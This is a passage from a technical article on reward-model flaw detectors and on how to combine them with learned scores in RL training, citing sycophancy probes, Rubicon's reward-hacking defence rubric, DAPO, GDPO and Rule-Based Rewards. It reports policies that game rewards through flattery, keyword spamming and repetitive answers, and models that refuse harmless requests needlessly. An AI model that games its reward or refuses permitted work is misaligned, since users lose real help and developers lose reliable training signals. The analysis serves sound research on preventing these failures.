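A developer can train a detector on labelled examples instead of writing a rule. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. One such detector, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for the flaw.

In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman trained such a probe to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations. They kept a fifth of their 398 labelled examples for testing. The probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly using activations from the 16th layer. This is encouraging, but the test set had only about 80 examples, and the researchers had used the test results to help choose the layer.

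The labelled examples replace a written definition, and they can be wrong in similar ways. In the first 100 examples, the assistant either agreed or disagreed with the user on a question of opinion. A probe trained only on these treated every kind of agreement as sycophantic, even agreement with facts. The researchers then added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

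Probes take little extra computation, because the reward model produces the activations anyway. But the developer needs access to the model's internals and has no written rule to read. Papadatos and Freedman instead looked at the score of each word in an answer about whether to stick to one's values. Words such as "authenticity" and "integrity" had the least sycophantic scores, which seems sensible. To fix a probe's mistakes, someone has to find more examples, label them and train the probe again, because there is no sentence to edit.

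The researchers subtracted the probe's score from UltraRM's reward and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Feedback on poems then depended less, instead of more, on whether the user liked the poem. They never trained a policy against the probe, which would have put it under much more pressure, and they cite earlier work that found probes to be brittle. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* shows that research on this general type of detector continued in 2026.

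### A published detector, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-written detector in unusual detail. The team built more than 10,000 rubrics and used rubric rewards to train Rubicon, a model for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks they found, and wrote a "Reward Hacking Defense Rubric" that they used in all later stages.

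The rubric looks for two things, praise of the user's question and praise of the answer itself. *Kimi K2*, published a few weeks earlier, has rules against the same two habits. In the Rubicon version, the instructions run roughly as follows:

1. Read the text and separate the main answer from any added explanation.
2. Take the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
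3. Report opening praise if this sentence is about the user's question and also praises it. The sample keywords are "good", "great", "excellent", "interesting", "important", "worth exploring" and "nice".
4. Search the whole text for praise of the answer. This can be a phrase such as "this response is" followed by a compliment, a remark after "Note:" that praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources, or a similar remark with a bold label.

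The detector outputs a true-or-false field for each kind of praise and a copy of any offending text. A flagged answer scores zero, whatever its other merits.

The prompt also gives labeled examples, but the labels are easy to read backwards. "PASS" means that the pattern is present, so an answer that passes gets no reward. "This is a great question" is a "PASS", and "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" is a "FAIL" because it praises a field, not the question. Among the self-praise examples, "The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response" is a "PASS" and "Physics is an objective science" is a "FAIL".

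Huang and colleagues call the detector a "deterministic heuristic filter", but the detector they print is a prompt for a language model. A language model may classify the same text differently from one run to the next, and it must judge whether an unlisted word like "perceptive" counts as praise. Perhaps "deterministic" refers to the fixed rule that turns a flag into a zero. Their appendix includes code for other tasks, such as a Python function that awards a point if a text contains the word "education". That check is deterministic, but it would also award the point to "I know nothing about education."

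Read literally, the defence rubric misses both of these flattering openings:

- "You have a sharper eye for this than most professionals."
- "Hi! What a brilliant question."

The first example praises the user, not the question. The second example's opening sentence is just "Hi!". A grader might still flag both, but only by going beyond its instructions.

The rubric could also flag a sound answer. Suppose a user asks whether "What are you proudest of?" would work in a job interview, and the model replies, "That is a good question for a first interview." The reply is about the user's question and praises it, so it meets both conditions. The grader's prompt includes only the model's answer, not the user's request for a verdict. The pattern for self-praise could similarly flag "This document is clear and complete, apart from clause 4," a normal comment on a contract the user has pasted in, because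 "document" is one of the nouns it lists.

Other flaws are outside its scope. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Before training, the model had replied that it doesn't have personal experiences. The team presents the trek answer as a success for a different rubric, which rewards a natural narrative voice, and some readers may take it as fiction. But a detector for invented experience would probably flag it, and the two rubrics would then conflict.

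Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric made training much more stable and allowed longer runs. They give no figures comparing runs with and without it, and no error rates for the detector. Rubicon's average on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.29 to 70.50, but that gain came from the whole training process.

### Precision, recall and rare flaws

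Two numbers summarise how well a detector works. Recall is the share of flawed answers that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends on how common the flaw is. If p is the proportion of answers with the flaw, r is recall and f is the false positive rate (the share of sound answers that the detector flags), then

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

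Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and runs on 10,000 answers. The table compares a policy that produces the flaw in 5% of answers with the same policy after training has cut this to 0.5%.

| | 5% flawed | 0.5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 500 | 50 |
| Flawed answers flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Sound answers flagged | 190 | 199 |
| Total flags | 640 | 244 |
| Precision | 70% | 18% |

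The detector's error rates haven't changed, but more than four out of five penalties now fall on sound answers. To keep precision at 70%, its false positive rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.2%. A developer who checks a sample of flags before training and finds most of them correct can't assume that most will still be correct by the end.

A detector with high accuracy in a balanced test can still have low precision when the flaw is rare. Suppose a developer turned the sycophancy probe's score into a flag that was wrong on 6% of sycophantic answers and 6% of sound ones. Its precision would be 45% if one answer in twenty were sycophantic, and 7% if one in two hundred were.

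The share of flags that are right also depends on the topic, which an average over all topics would hide. At the rates of excessive praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4, and with the error rates in the table, 98% of flags would be right on moral reasoning but at most 56% on mathematics, chemistry or economics.

The share of answers flagged is a poor guide to how much of the flaw remains. In the example, flags fall from 6.4% of answers to 2.4%, although the flaw has become ten times rarer. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

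share of flawed answers = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

This recovers the true rate of 0.5%, but the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the developer believed the false positive rate was 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would be about 1.1%, more than double the true rate.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people only have to read flagged answers. If they read 200, an estimate of 70% is accurate to within about six percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on the flawed answers the detector missed. After training in the example, there are 5 of these among 9,756 unflagged answers, so a reader would find about one for every 2,000 answers read.

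A practical alternative is to build test cases, for instance by adding an undeserved compliment to good answers and counting how many the detector flags. This measures recall only for the kinds of flattery the developer thought of. The test set also needs good answers that contain the surface feature the detector looks for, such as deserved compliments. Without them, the false positive rate will look lower than it is.

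Even experienced teachers agreed only moderately about what counts as praise, so some of a praise detector's apparent errors will be cases where people disagree. It makes sense to have more than one person label the apparent errors before rewriting the rule.

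## Sums, gates and vetoes: combining detectors with the learned score

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer, so a developer who has a reward model and several detectors must combine their outputs into one number. The formula determines which flaws a high learned score can offset, and so whether a flattering answer, for example, can still get the top reward.

### Five formulas and three answers

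In the formulas below, R is the learned score, w is the detector's weight, and d is 1 if the detector flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

A weighted sum subtracts a fixed price for each flag:

reward = R − w × d

When a detector subtracts a penalty w from the learned score, a flawed answer still beats a sound one if its learned score is higher by more than w. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores rubrics of yes-or-no criteria with a normalised sum, which divides the weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight. Each criterion therefore matters less as the rubric grows. A rule against flattery is worth a tenth of the reward in a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, and a twentieth in a rubric of twenty.

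A graded penalty replaces the flag with a severity s between 0 and 1:

reward = R − w × s

A mild flaw now reduces the reward only slightly. The policy earns more reward by reducing a flaw even if it can't eliminate it, but it may also keep a mild version because the remaining penalty is small.

A gate grants the learned score only if the answer passes the check:

reward = R if d = 0, and 0 if d = 1

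The gate doesn't affect other rewards, such as a point for keeping to a word limit, so a flagged answer can still earn them. A veto cancels those too, and Rubicon's defence rubric uses one to give flagged answers a reward of zero.

A saturating sum limits how much an answer can gain from any one component. The simplest version has a hard cap:

reward = min(R, cap) − w × d

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan in under 200 words. A plain answer identifies the main weakness and has a learned score of 5. A warm answer gives better advice but opens with an undeserved "Lovely idea!", and scores 7. A gushing answer calls the plan visionary in every paragraph, runs over the limit, and scores 10. The detector flags the last two, with severities of 0.2 and 1. The first two answers earn a point for staying within the limit (c = 1). With a weight of 3 and a cap of 6, the totals are as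 follows.

| Form | Reward | Plain | Warm | Gushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | R + c | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Weighted sum | R + c − 3d | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Graded penalty | R + c − 3s | 6 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Gate | c, plus R if there is no flag | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Veto | R + c if there is no flag, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating sum | min(R, 6) + c − 3d | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The weighted sum gives the worst result here. It ranks the gushing answer first and the warm one last, because both receive the same penalty and only the gushing answer has a learned score high enough to offset it. The graded penalty puts the warm answer first, which many people would accept, but it still ranks the gushing answer above the plain one, as it would for any weight below 4. The gate and the veto both put the plain answer first, but the gate still distinguishes the two flagged answers by their length.

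The saturating sum also ranks the plain answer first, because the gushing answer gets no credit for its last four points of learned score. But a cap also creates ties among good answers. Zhang and colleagues argue from theory that a reward's accuracy among the highest-scoring answers matters most for training, and rubrics are already weak there. Their initial rubrics picked the better of two answers 66.2% of the time when a weaker model had written both, but only 40.3% when a stronger model had, with ties counted as errors. Perhaps for this reason, Huang and colleagues combine saturation in Rubicon's reward with a second function that widens the differences between high scores.

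Zero also has to be a bad score for a gate or veto to work, but learned scores have no natural zero. The OpenAssistant reward model, for example, gave doubtful openings an average of −1.86, so a veto that set their reward to zero would have raised it on average. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, avoids this by using a negative value. An answer that reaches the length limit before it finishes gets −0.5. A finished answer gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if the policy left out its reasoning, which it might otherwise do as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. Oddly, this means that a finished answer with no reasoning and a rubric score below 0.1 gets a lower reward than an unfinished one.

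### Two sums in use

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes a simple sum. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in an earlier version this reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a reward for consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The language-consistency ratio is added directly to the total reward, along with the rewards for correct answers and proper format. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, it adds at most one point. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, a correct answer with a fifth of its reasoning in the wrong language gets 1.8 from these two rewards, while a wrong answer with perfectly consistent reasoning gets 1.

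The ratio has more influence when all the answers in a group are correct, because it may then be the only difference between them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small gaps. Two correct answers with ratios of 0.98 and 1 get the same advantages as two with ratios of 0.5 and 1.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The comparison covered only the small model, so the effect on the full-size model's performance is unclear.

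For general prompts, DeepSeek didn't combine helpfulness and safety scores. Each prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the answers. This prevents helpfulness from offsetting unsafe content on safety prompts, but it also means the safety model doesn't check answers to helpfulness prompts.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, contains a well-known graded penalty. The team was training a model on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They added a penalty that depends on the answer's length L in tokens (words or pieces of words):

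| Length of answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 |
| 16,384 to 20,480 tokens | (16,384 − L) / 4,096 |
| Over 20,480 tokens | −1 |

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer at the upper limit gets 0, still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The policy can raise its reward by shortening a long answer, but not if that makes a correct answer wrong.

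The team first used a flat penalty on every answer that ran past the limit, which punished sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving those answers out of training raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and the graded penalty then raised it to 41%. The team added its techniques one after another, so the graded penalty might have raised accuracy by more or less than three points if they had been added in a different order.

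Other researchers still use this penalty, but its size has to suit the scale of the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the original penalty would give a correct answer at the length limit the same total as a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) halves the penalty to restore the original balance. *DARTS* (2026) found that increasing the penalty lowered performance by 2–7% across several tasks.

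A penalty for praise could have the same shape. It would be zero for one mild compliment and rise with more praise, up to a maximum. The maximum would keep a long, friendly and correct answer from scoring below a curt wrong one.

### Gates and thresholds

A weighted sum can fail even when its weights reflect the developer's priorities. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, studied rewards of unequal difficulty, such as solving a mathematics problem and keeping the solution short. The policy often optimized the easier reward even when the harder one had a larger weight. They recommend a gate that grants the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. Models trained this way did better on the harder objective than models trained only with larger weights.

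Most flaws are easy to avoid if the answer doesn't have to be useful. For example, the one-word answer "No" contains no compliments, lectures or invented credentials. So if a developer gives a point for having no flaws, it makes sense to give it only to answers that reach some minimum quality.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a policy only for meeting constraints that code can check, such as "mention this word at least five times". When asked how a flower shop should set its prices and told to include several keywords, the trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and ignored the question.

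Their remedy combines the constraint reward V with a learned score S:

| Constraint reward | Learned score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| V > 0 | S > 7 | V + 1 |
| V > 0 | S ≤ 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V ≤ 0 | Any | V |

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If V is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the three totals are 2, 0.5 and 0. The learned score counts only if the answer passes the constraint check, and a score far above 7 earns nothing extra, which limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model. But the keyword list still gets 0.5, more than an excellent answer that misses the constraint, which gets 0.

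The rule can also penalize partial success. If V is the proportion of constraints met, an answer with a low learned score that meets one constraint out of three gets 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17, which is less than an answer that meets none gets.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared the results on three benchmarks. IFEval tests constraints that the model had trained on, IFBench tests new ones, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

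| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Mixed rule | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed rule prevented most of the loss in quality, but it also eliminated about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of that shortfall, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and the team describes about 2,000 as typical. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) criticises such mixtures for improving one ability at the expense of the other without fixing the underlying problem, and the figures are consistent with that.

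*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) combines a conditional bonus with a veto, and tests what happens without each part. It uses the model from before training to calculate how probable an answer would be if the request had no constraints. A keyword list is very improbable because hardly anyone would answer the request that way, while endless repetition is highly probable because each phrase is easy to predict from the one before. The reward includes a bonus of 0.1 if the answer meets at least one constraint and its probability falls within a normal range. An answer below the range keeps its constraint reward but gets no bonus. If the probability is above the range, a veto sets the whole reward to zero.

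In the table below, all results come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 tokens |
| Constraint check only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 tokens |
| Bonus that rises with probability | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 tokens |
| Range with no lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 tokens |
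| Range with no veto above it | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 tokens |
| Full rule | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 tokens |

The bonus that rises with probability also went only to answers that met at least one constraint, but the policy still exploited it by writing long, repetitive answers. Adding the veto to the range raised quality by half a point and lowered constraint satisfaction by about two percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence for a veto, though only on a small model. Across all five models and settings that Yoon and colleagues tested, the full rule raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality about the same. The constraint check alone raised satisfaction to 44.93% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96.

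Multiplication gives a gate with intermediate positions. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5, according to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. On safety-related prompts, one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer with a serious violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. An answer with a borderline violation can still score higher than a safe one. For example, an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, slightly more than a perfectly safe answer with 0.6 for helpfulness. A safety score of 0.7 also takes more points from a very helpful answer than from an unhelpful one.

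The helpfulness score gives credit for a clear refusal that suggests safe alternatives, so the policy can earn a reward even when a full answer would be dangerous. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse, and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. But the researchers also changed the example answers used earlier in training, so the multiplication may not account for all of the improvement.

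### What a veto costs

The main argument for a veto is that a high learned score can't offset a detected flaw. With a weighted sum, a developer has to set the penalty by guessing how much flattery might raise the learned score, and training may later produce flattering answers that raise it by more. A veto doesn't require this guess, but an answer whose flaw the detector misses still keeps its full reward.

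False positives are much more harmful under a veto than under a sum. For example, in a group of eight sound answers, four might have a learned score of 5, three a score of 6, and the best a score of 8. The table gives the GRPO advantages when the detector wrongly flags the best answer.

| Treatment of the best answer | Four answers with 5 | Three answers with 6 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | −0.77 | +0.26 | +2.32 |
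| Penalty of 1 | −0.90 | +0.54 | +1.98 |
| Veto | +0.13 | +0.67 | −2.56 |

With a penalty of 1, training still reinforces the best answer most strongly, even though the detector flagged it by mistake. Under the veto, training strongly discourages the best answer because of that mistake and makes the four weakest answers slightly more likely.

As the flaw becomes rarer during training, false positives make up a growing share of the detector's flags, so a veto that was useful early on could later penalize mostly good answers.

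The opposite problem occurs when the flaw is very common. If the detector vetoes every answer in a group, all the rewards are zero and so are the advantages, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt except through any KL penalty. Suppose the policy flatters the user in 90% of its answers to a certain prompt and the detector catches every case. Then 43% of groups of eight will contain only flattering answers, as will 19% of groups of sixteen. If the policy flatters in 99% of its answers, the figure for groups of eight rises to 92%.

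*DAPO* discards groups with equal rewards and samples other prompts until the batch is full. In the paper's step-by-step results, this raised AIME accuracy from 42% to 50%. Discarding works well when the rewards are equal because the problem is too easy or too hard. With a veto, it would also discard the prompts on which the policy flatters most reliably, so training would skip the worst cases.

A weighted sum doesn't solve this either, because a penalty applied equally to every answer in a group cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The advantages then depend only on the learned score, which may be highest for the most flattering answer. A graded penalty helps because it can penalise the least flattering of eight flattering answers less than the others. A developer could therefore start with a graded penalty and add a veto for severe cases once the policy often produces sound answers.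 Even then, the veto needs a detector with a very low false positive rate.

### Detectors that overlap

Several detectors may penalize the same sentence. "What a brilliant question!" could trigger a phrase list, a check on the first sentence and a grader's criterion against flattery. If each has a weight of 1, the sentence lowers the reward by 3 points. A compliment in the fourth paragraph, in words the list doesn't include, triggers only the grader's criterion and lowers the reward by 1. The policy can recover 2 points by moving and rewording the compliment, without making the answer any less flattering.

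One solution is to group the detectors for each flaw and charge only the largest penalty in the group:

penalty = max(w₁ × d₁, w₂ × d₂, w₃ × d₃)

Both compliments now carry a 1-point penalty. Penalties for separate flaws can still add up. "As a fellow founder, I can tell you this plan is brilliant" contains both an invented experience and flattery, and it seems reasonable to penalize both.

Double counting also reduces the influence of the learned score. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when GRPO normalises a sum, the component with the largest scale dominates it. Suppose three detectors each subtract 1 from the reward of half the answers in a group, and the learned score is independent of the detectors and has a standard deviation of 1. If the detectors are also independent of one another, the learned score accounts for 57% of the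 variance in the total reward. If they always flag the same answers, its share falls to 31%.

Detectors that penalise opposite traits can cancel out. Suppose one penalises hedging and another penalises confident language, both by 1 point, and every answer in a group triggers exactly one of them. Every answer then loses 1 point, so only the learned score separates them. If that score varies between 5.00 and 5.01, GRPO magnifies a meaningless difference into full-sized advantages. Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately before adding them up, which stops the component with the largest scale from dominating but doesn't help here, because the two normalised penalties still cancel out and the learned score's tiny differences are still magnified. Their method also makes rare flags risky. If a detector flags one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 from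 the detector alone, before weighting, whether the flag is right or wrong.

Vetoes avoid double counting, since a second veto can't lower a reward that is already zero. But their false positives accumulate. Ten independent vetoes, each wrong on 2% of sound answers, would together cancel the reward of about 18% of them. If all ten made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 2%.

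## Setting the weights

A detector's weight sets how much its output affects the reward. If the weight is too small, the policy keeps producing the flaw because the learned score still rewards it. Too large a weight makes the policy avoid everything the detector might flag, including sound answers.

### Weights chosen by hand

The simplest method is to pick a weight for the penalty, train the policy, read its answers and adjust. The right weight depends on the scale of the reward model. Suppose an undeserved compliment adds 0.5 to the learned score. A penalty of 1 then more than cancels the gain. If the developer retrains the reward model and the same compliment now adds 3 points, the old penalty leaves the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The scale can change because the Bradley–Terry formula ties the gap between two scores to how consistently raters choose one answer over the other. A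 reward model trained on comparisons where raters mostly agreed therefore spreads its scores further apart than one trained on comparisons where they were split.

In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, the necessary weight has an exact formula. Suppose the flaw always adds g points to the learned score and the detector catches every case. To move the flaw from its old frequency to a target frequency, the weight has to be

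w = g + (1/β) × ln(old odds / target odds)

where β is the optimisation pressure. If g and β are both 1, cutting a flaw from 50% of answers to 2% takes a weight of 4.9. Starting from 90%, it takes 7.1. A habit that is already common needs a larger penalty, even if the reward model likes it no more than a rare one.

In practice g varies from answer to answer. A developer can estimate it by adding the flaw to copies of good answers and scoring both versions. A weight based on the average gain will still be too small for the prompts on which flattery raises the score most.

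### Rule-Based Rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fit the weights to ranked examples instead of guessing them. Their work at OpenAI concerned when and how a model should refuse requests for unsafe content. They started with a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness. A written policy assigned one of three responses to each kind of request: a firm refusal with a brief apology, a gentler refusal for people who talk about harming themselves, or a full answer.

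The team then broke the policy down into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. "Judgmental", for example, means the answer criticises the user's request or values, as in "That request is reprehensible." Another proposition covers claims to human emotions, opinions or personal experiences, and so overlaps with false authority. Whether a proposition counts for or against an answer depends on the request. Advice to seek professional help counts against a firm refusal, but a gentle refusal must include it.

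A language model grader reads the answer with a separate prompt for each proposition and may reply only "yes" or "no". The reward uses the grader's probability of "yes", written φ, so an answer with φ = 0.5 for "judgmental" gets half the penalty of one with φ = 1. Unlike the graded penalty described earlier, this one scales with the grader's confidence that the flaw is present, not with the flaw's severity. A mild reproach in obvious wording can get φ = 0.95, while a crueller but subtler one gets 0.5.

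Mu and colleagues added five broader features by multiplying the relevant probabilities together and rescaling the results. These give the probability that the answer as a whole is ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical, or in breach of the content rules. The total reward is

R = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_rm is the learned score and N is between 18 and 23, depending on the type of response. A bad feature should end up with a negative weight.

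### Fitting the weights to ranked answers

To fit the weights, the team needed answers whose order from best to worst was known. They had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a firm refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the forbidden content. Automatic checks confirmed that each answer had the intended traits. The written rules determined the order, so no human had to rank the answers.

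For every pair in which answer A should beat answer B, the fitting procedure calculates a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(B) − R(A))

The loss is zero when A leads by at least the margin of 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The procedure searches for weights that minimize the average loss over all pairs.

A single pair shows how this works. Suppose the reward model gives an ideal refusal 0.5 and a judgmental one 1.5, and the grader's probabilities for "judgmental" are 0.1 and 0.9. With only this feature, the totals are

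ideal: 0.5 + 0.1w

judgmental: 1.5 + 0.9w

The ideal refusal leads by −1 − 0.8w, so w must be −2.5 or lower for a lead of at least 1. At −2.5, the ideal refusal totals 0.25 and the other answer totals −0.75. A weight of −1.25 would only make the two answers equal.

The necessary weight changes with the reward model's scale and with the grader's certainty:

| Change to the example | Learned scores | Grader's probabilities | Highest weight that works |
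|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | −2.5 |
| Perfect grader | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 1 | −2 |
| Less certain grader | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −5 |
| Scores three times as large | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | −5 |

Fitting accounts for both effects, so a developer who replaces the reward model can just refit the weights. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The procedure also penalises large weights slightly. Together with the margin, this stops the rules from overriding the learned score more than the examples require.

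The same kind of data lets a developer test the reward before training. Mu and colleagues counted how often the total reward ranked a faulty answer above the ideal one on held-out prompts. With their largest grader, this happened in 0.28% of comparisons for firm refusals, 0.51% for gentle refusals and 1.52% for full answers. With the smallest grader, the figures were about 5%, 23% and 33%.

But a fitted weight is only large enough to rank the synthetic answers correctly. If the policy later writes a judgmental answer with a learned score of 6, a weight of −2.5 won't put it below the ideal refusal in the example.

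The team also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave an ideal answer 1 point and the worst kind −1, with the other categories in between, and then multiplied everything by 10 for a second run. The table compares the resulting medium-sized models. (The paper's table of raw results seems to have the headings of its two safety columns swapped for these runs, so the columns here follow the description in its text.)

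| Rule weights | No forbidden content | No needless refusal | Ideal style of firm refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Set by hand, up to 1 point | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, up to 10 points | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Small weights removed most of the forbidden content but hardly affected how the model refused. The style rules probably needed more weight, though a developer who saw only the second row might conclude that they didn't work. The fitted weights gave the best style and the fewest needless refusals of the three sets, but also the most forbidden content, so a developer who cared mainly about preventing forbidden content might prefer the hand-set weights.

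### How well the rules worked

The method needed little human labelling. Researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 answers and used these labels to improve the grader's prompts. On this set, average accuracy was 43.8% for the smallest grader, 68.1% and 74.8% for the middle two, and 93.6% for the largest. The smallest grader did worse than guessing, which would give about 50% on a yes-or-no question. The 93.6% may be slightly too high, since the team had tuned the prompts on answers from the same set. For "judgmental", the largest grader reached 91.2%, which would still mean many false positives if judgmental answers were rare.

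The main experiment compared three large models. One was trained only on helpfulness, one also used safety comparisons from human annotators, and one used the rules. All three were trained with PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing answers within a group. Researchers then judged the models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer.

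| Training | No forbidden content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. The rule-trained model clearly outscores the model with human safety data. Its lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and could be chance. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the difference was much larger, with the helpfulness-only model avoiding forbidden content 69% of the time and the rule-trained model 96%.

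The human-data model was also a repaired version, because the first attempt refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only about a third of the harmless prompts in its preference data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as useful answers. The team had to add more such examples. Rules, by contrast, directly reduce the reward whenever the policy refuses needlessly.

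Mu and colleagues' internal evaluation partly overlapped with their reward. It used the same propositions and the same kind of grader, though with new prompts and without the fitted weights. If the grader fails to detect a flaw, training could exploit that failure and the evaluation would miss it too. The overlap seems to have done little harm for forbidden content and needless refusals. Human judges gave the rule-trained model higher marks than the internal evaluation did (97.1 against 94.4), and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, classified 95% of its answers to unsafe prompts as safe.

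The evidence on tone is weaker because the human judges recorded whether a model refused or complied, not whether it was judgmental. The figures for refusal style therefore depend entirely on the overlapping measure. Even on that measure, the medium-sized model with human safety data did better than the rule-trained one, with 93.8% ideal refusals against 76.7%.

The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and one result shows why the rules have to be in the reward. The medium-sized model first learned to imitate ideal refusals from the synthetic data, after which 56.2% of its firm refusals had the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness score then reduced this to zero. When the model skipped the imitation step but was trained with the rules, the figure was 61.7%, although it refused harmless requests more often.

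Removing the learned score on safety-related prompts changed little, except that needless refusals rose slightly. Using smaller graders also increased needless refusals. Adding the rules to a reward model that favoured refusing cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points.

The mix of training prompts also mattered. The model's gentle refusals were poor at first, and the team improved them by including about four times as many prompts that called for one. It therefore makes sense to check how often a detector applies during training before increasing its weight.

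Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays. Later rubric systems, including Rubicon, have applied written criteria to such tasks. OpenAI has moved away from sorting requests into those to refuse and those to answer, a division that its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as brittle when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 on the product of helpfulness and safety scores described earlier.

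### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much of a flaw is tolerable than how many points it should cost. Constrained training starts from such a limit. It maximises the learned score on condition that the detector flags no more than, say, 2% of answers. The weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, changes during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (flag rate − limit))

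The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. With a limit of 2%, η = 10 and a starting λ of 1, flag rates of 12%, 7%, 3% and 1% in successive batches move λ to 2, 2.5, 2.6 and then 2.5. The penalty rises while the flag rate is above the limit and falls when it is below. This also deals with the problem of scale, because if a new reward model gives flattery a larger reward, λ keeps rising until the flag rate is back within the limit.

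Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to language models. They asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately, and trained one model on each set of judgements. The cost model, trained on the harmfulness judgements, gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. A multiplier then rises or falls with the average cost.

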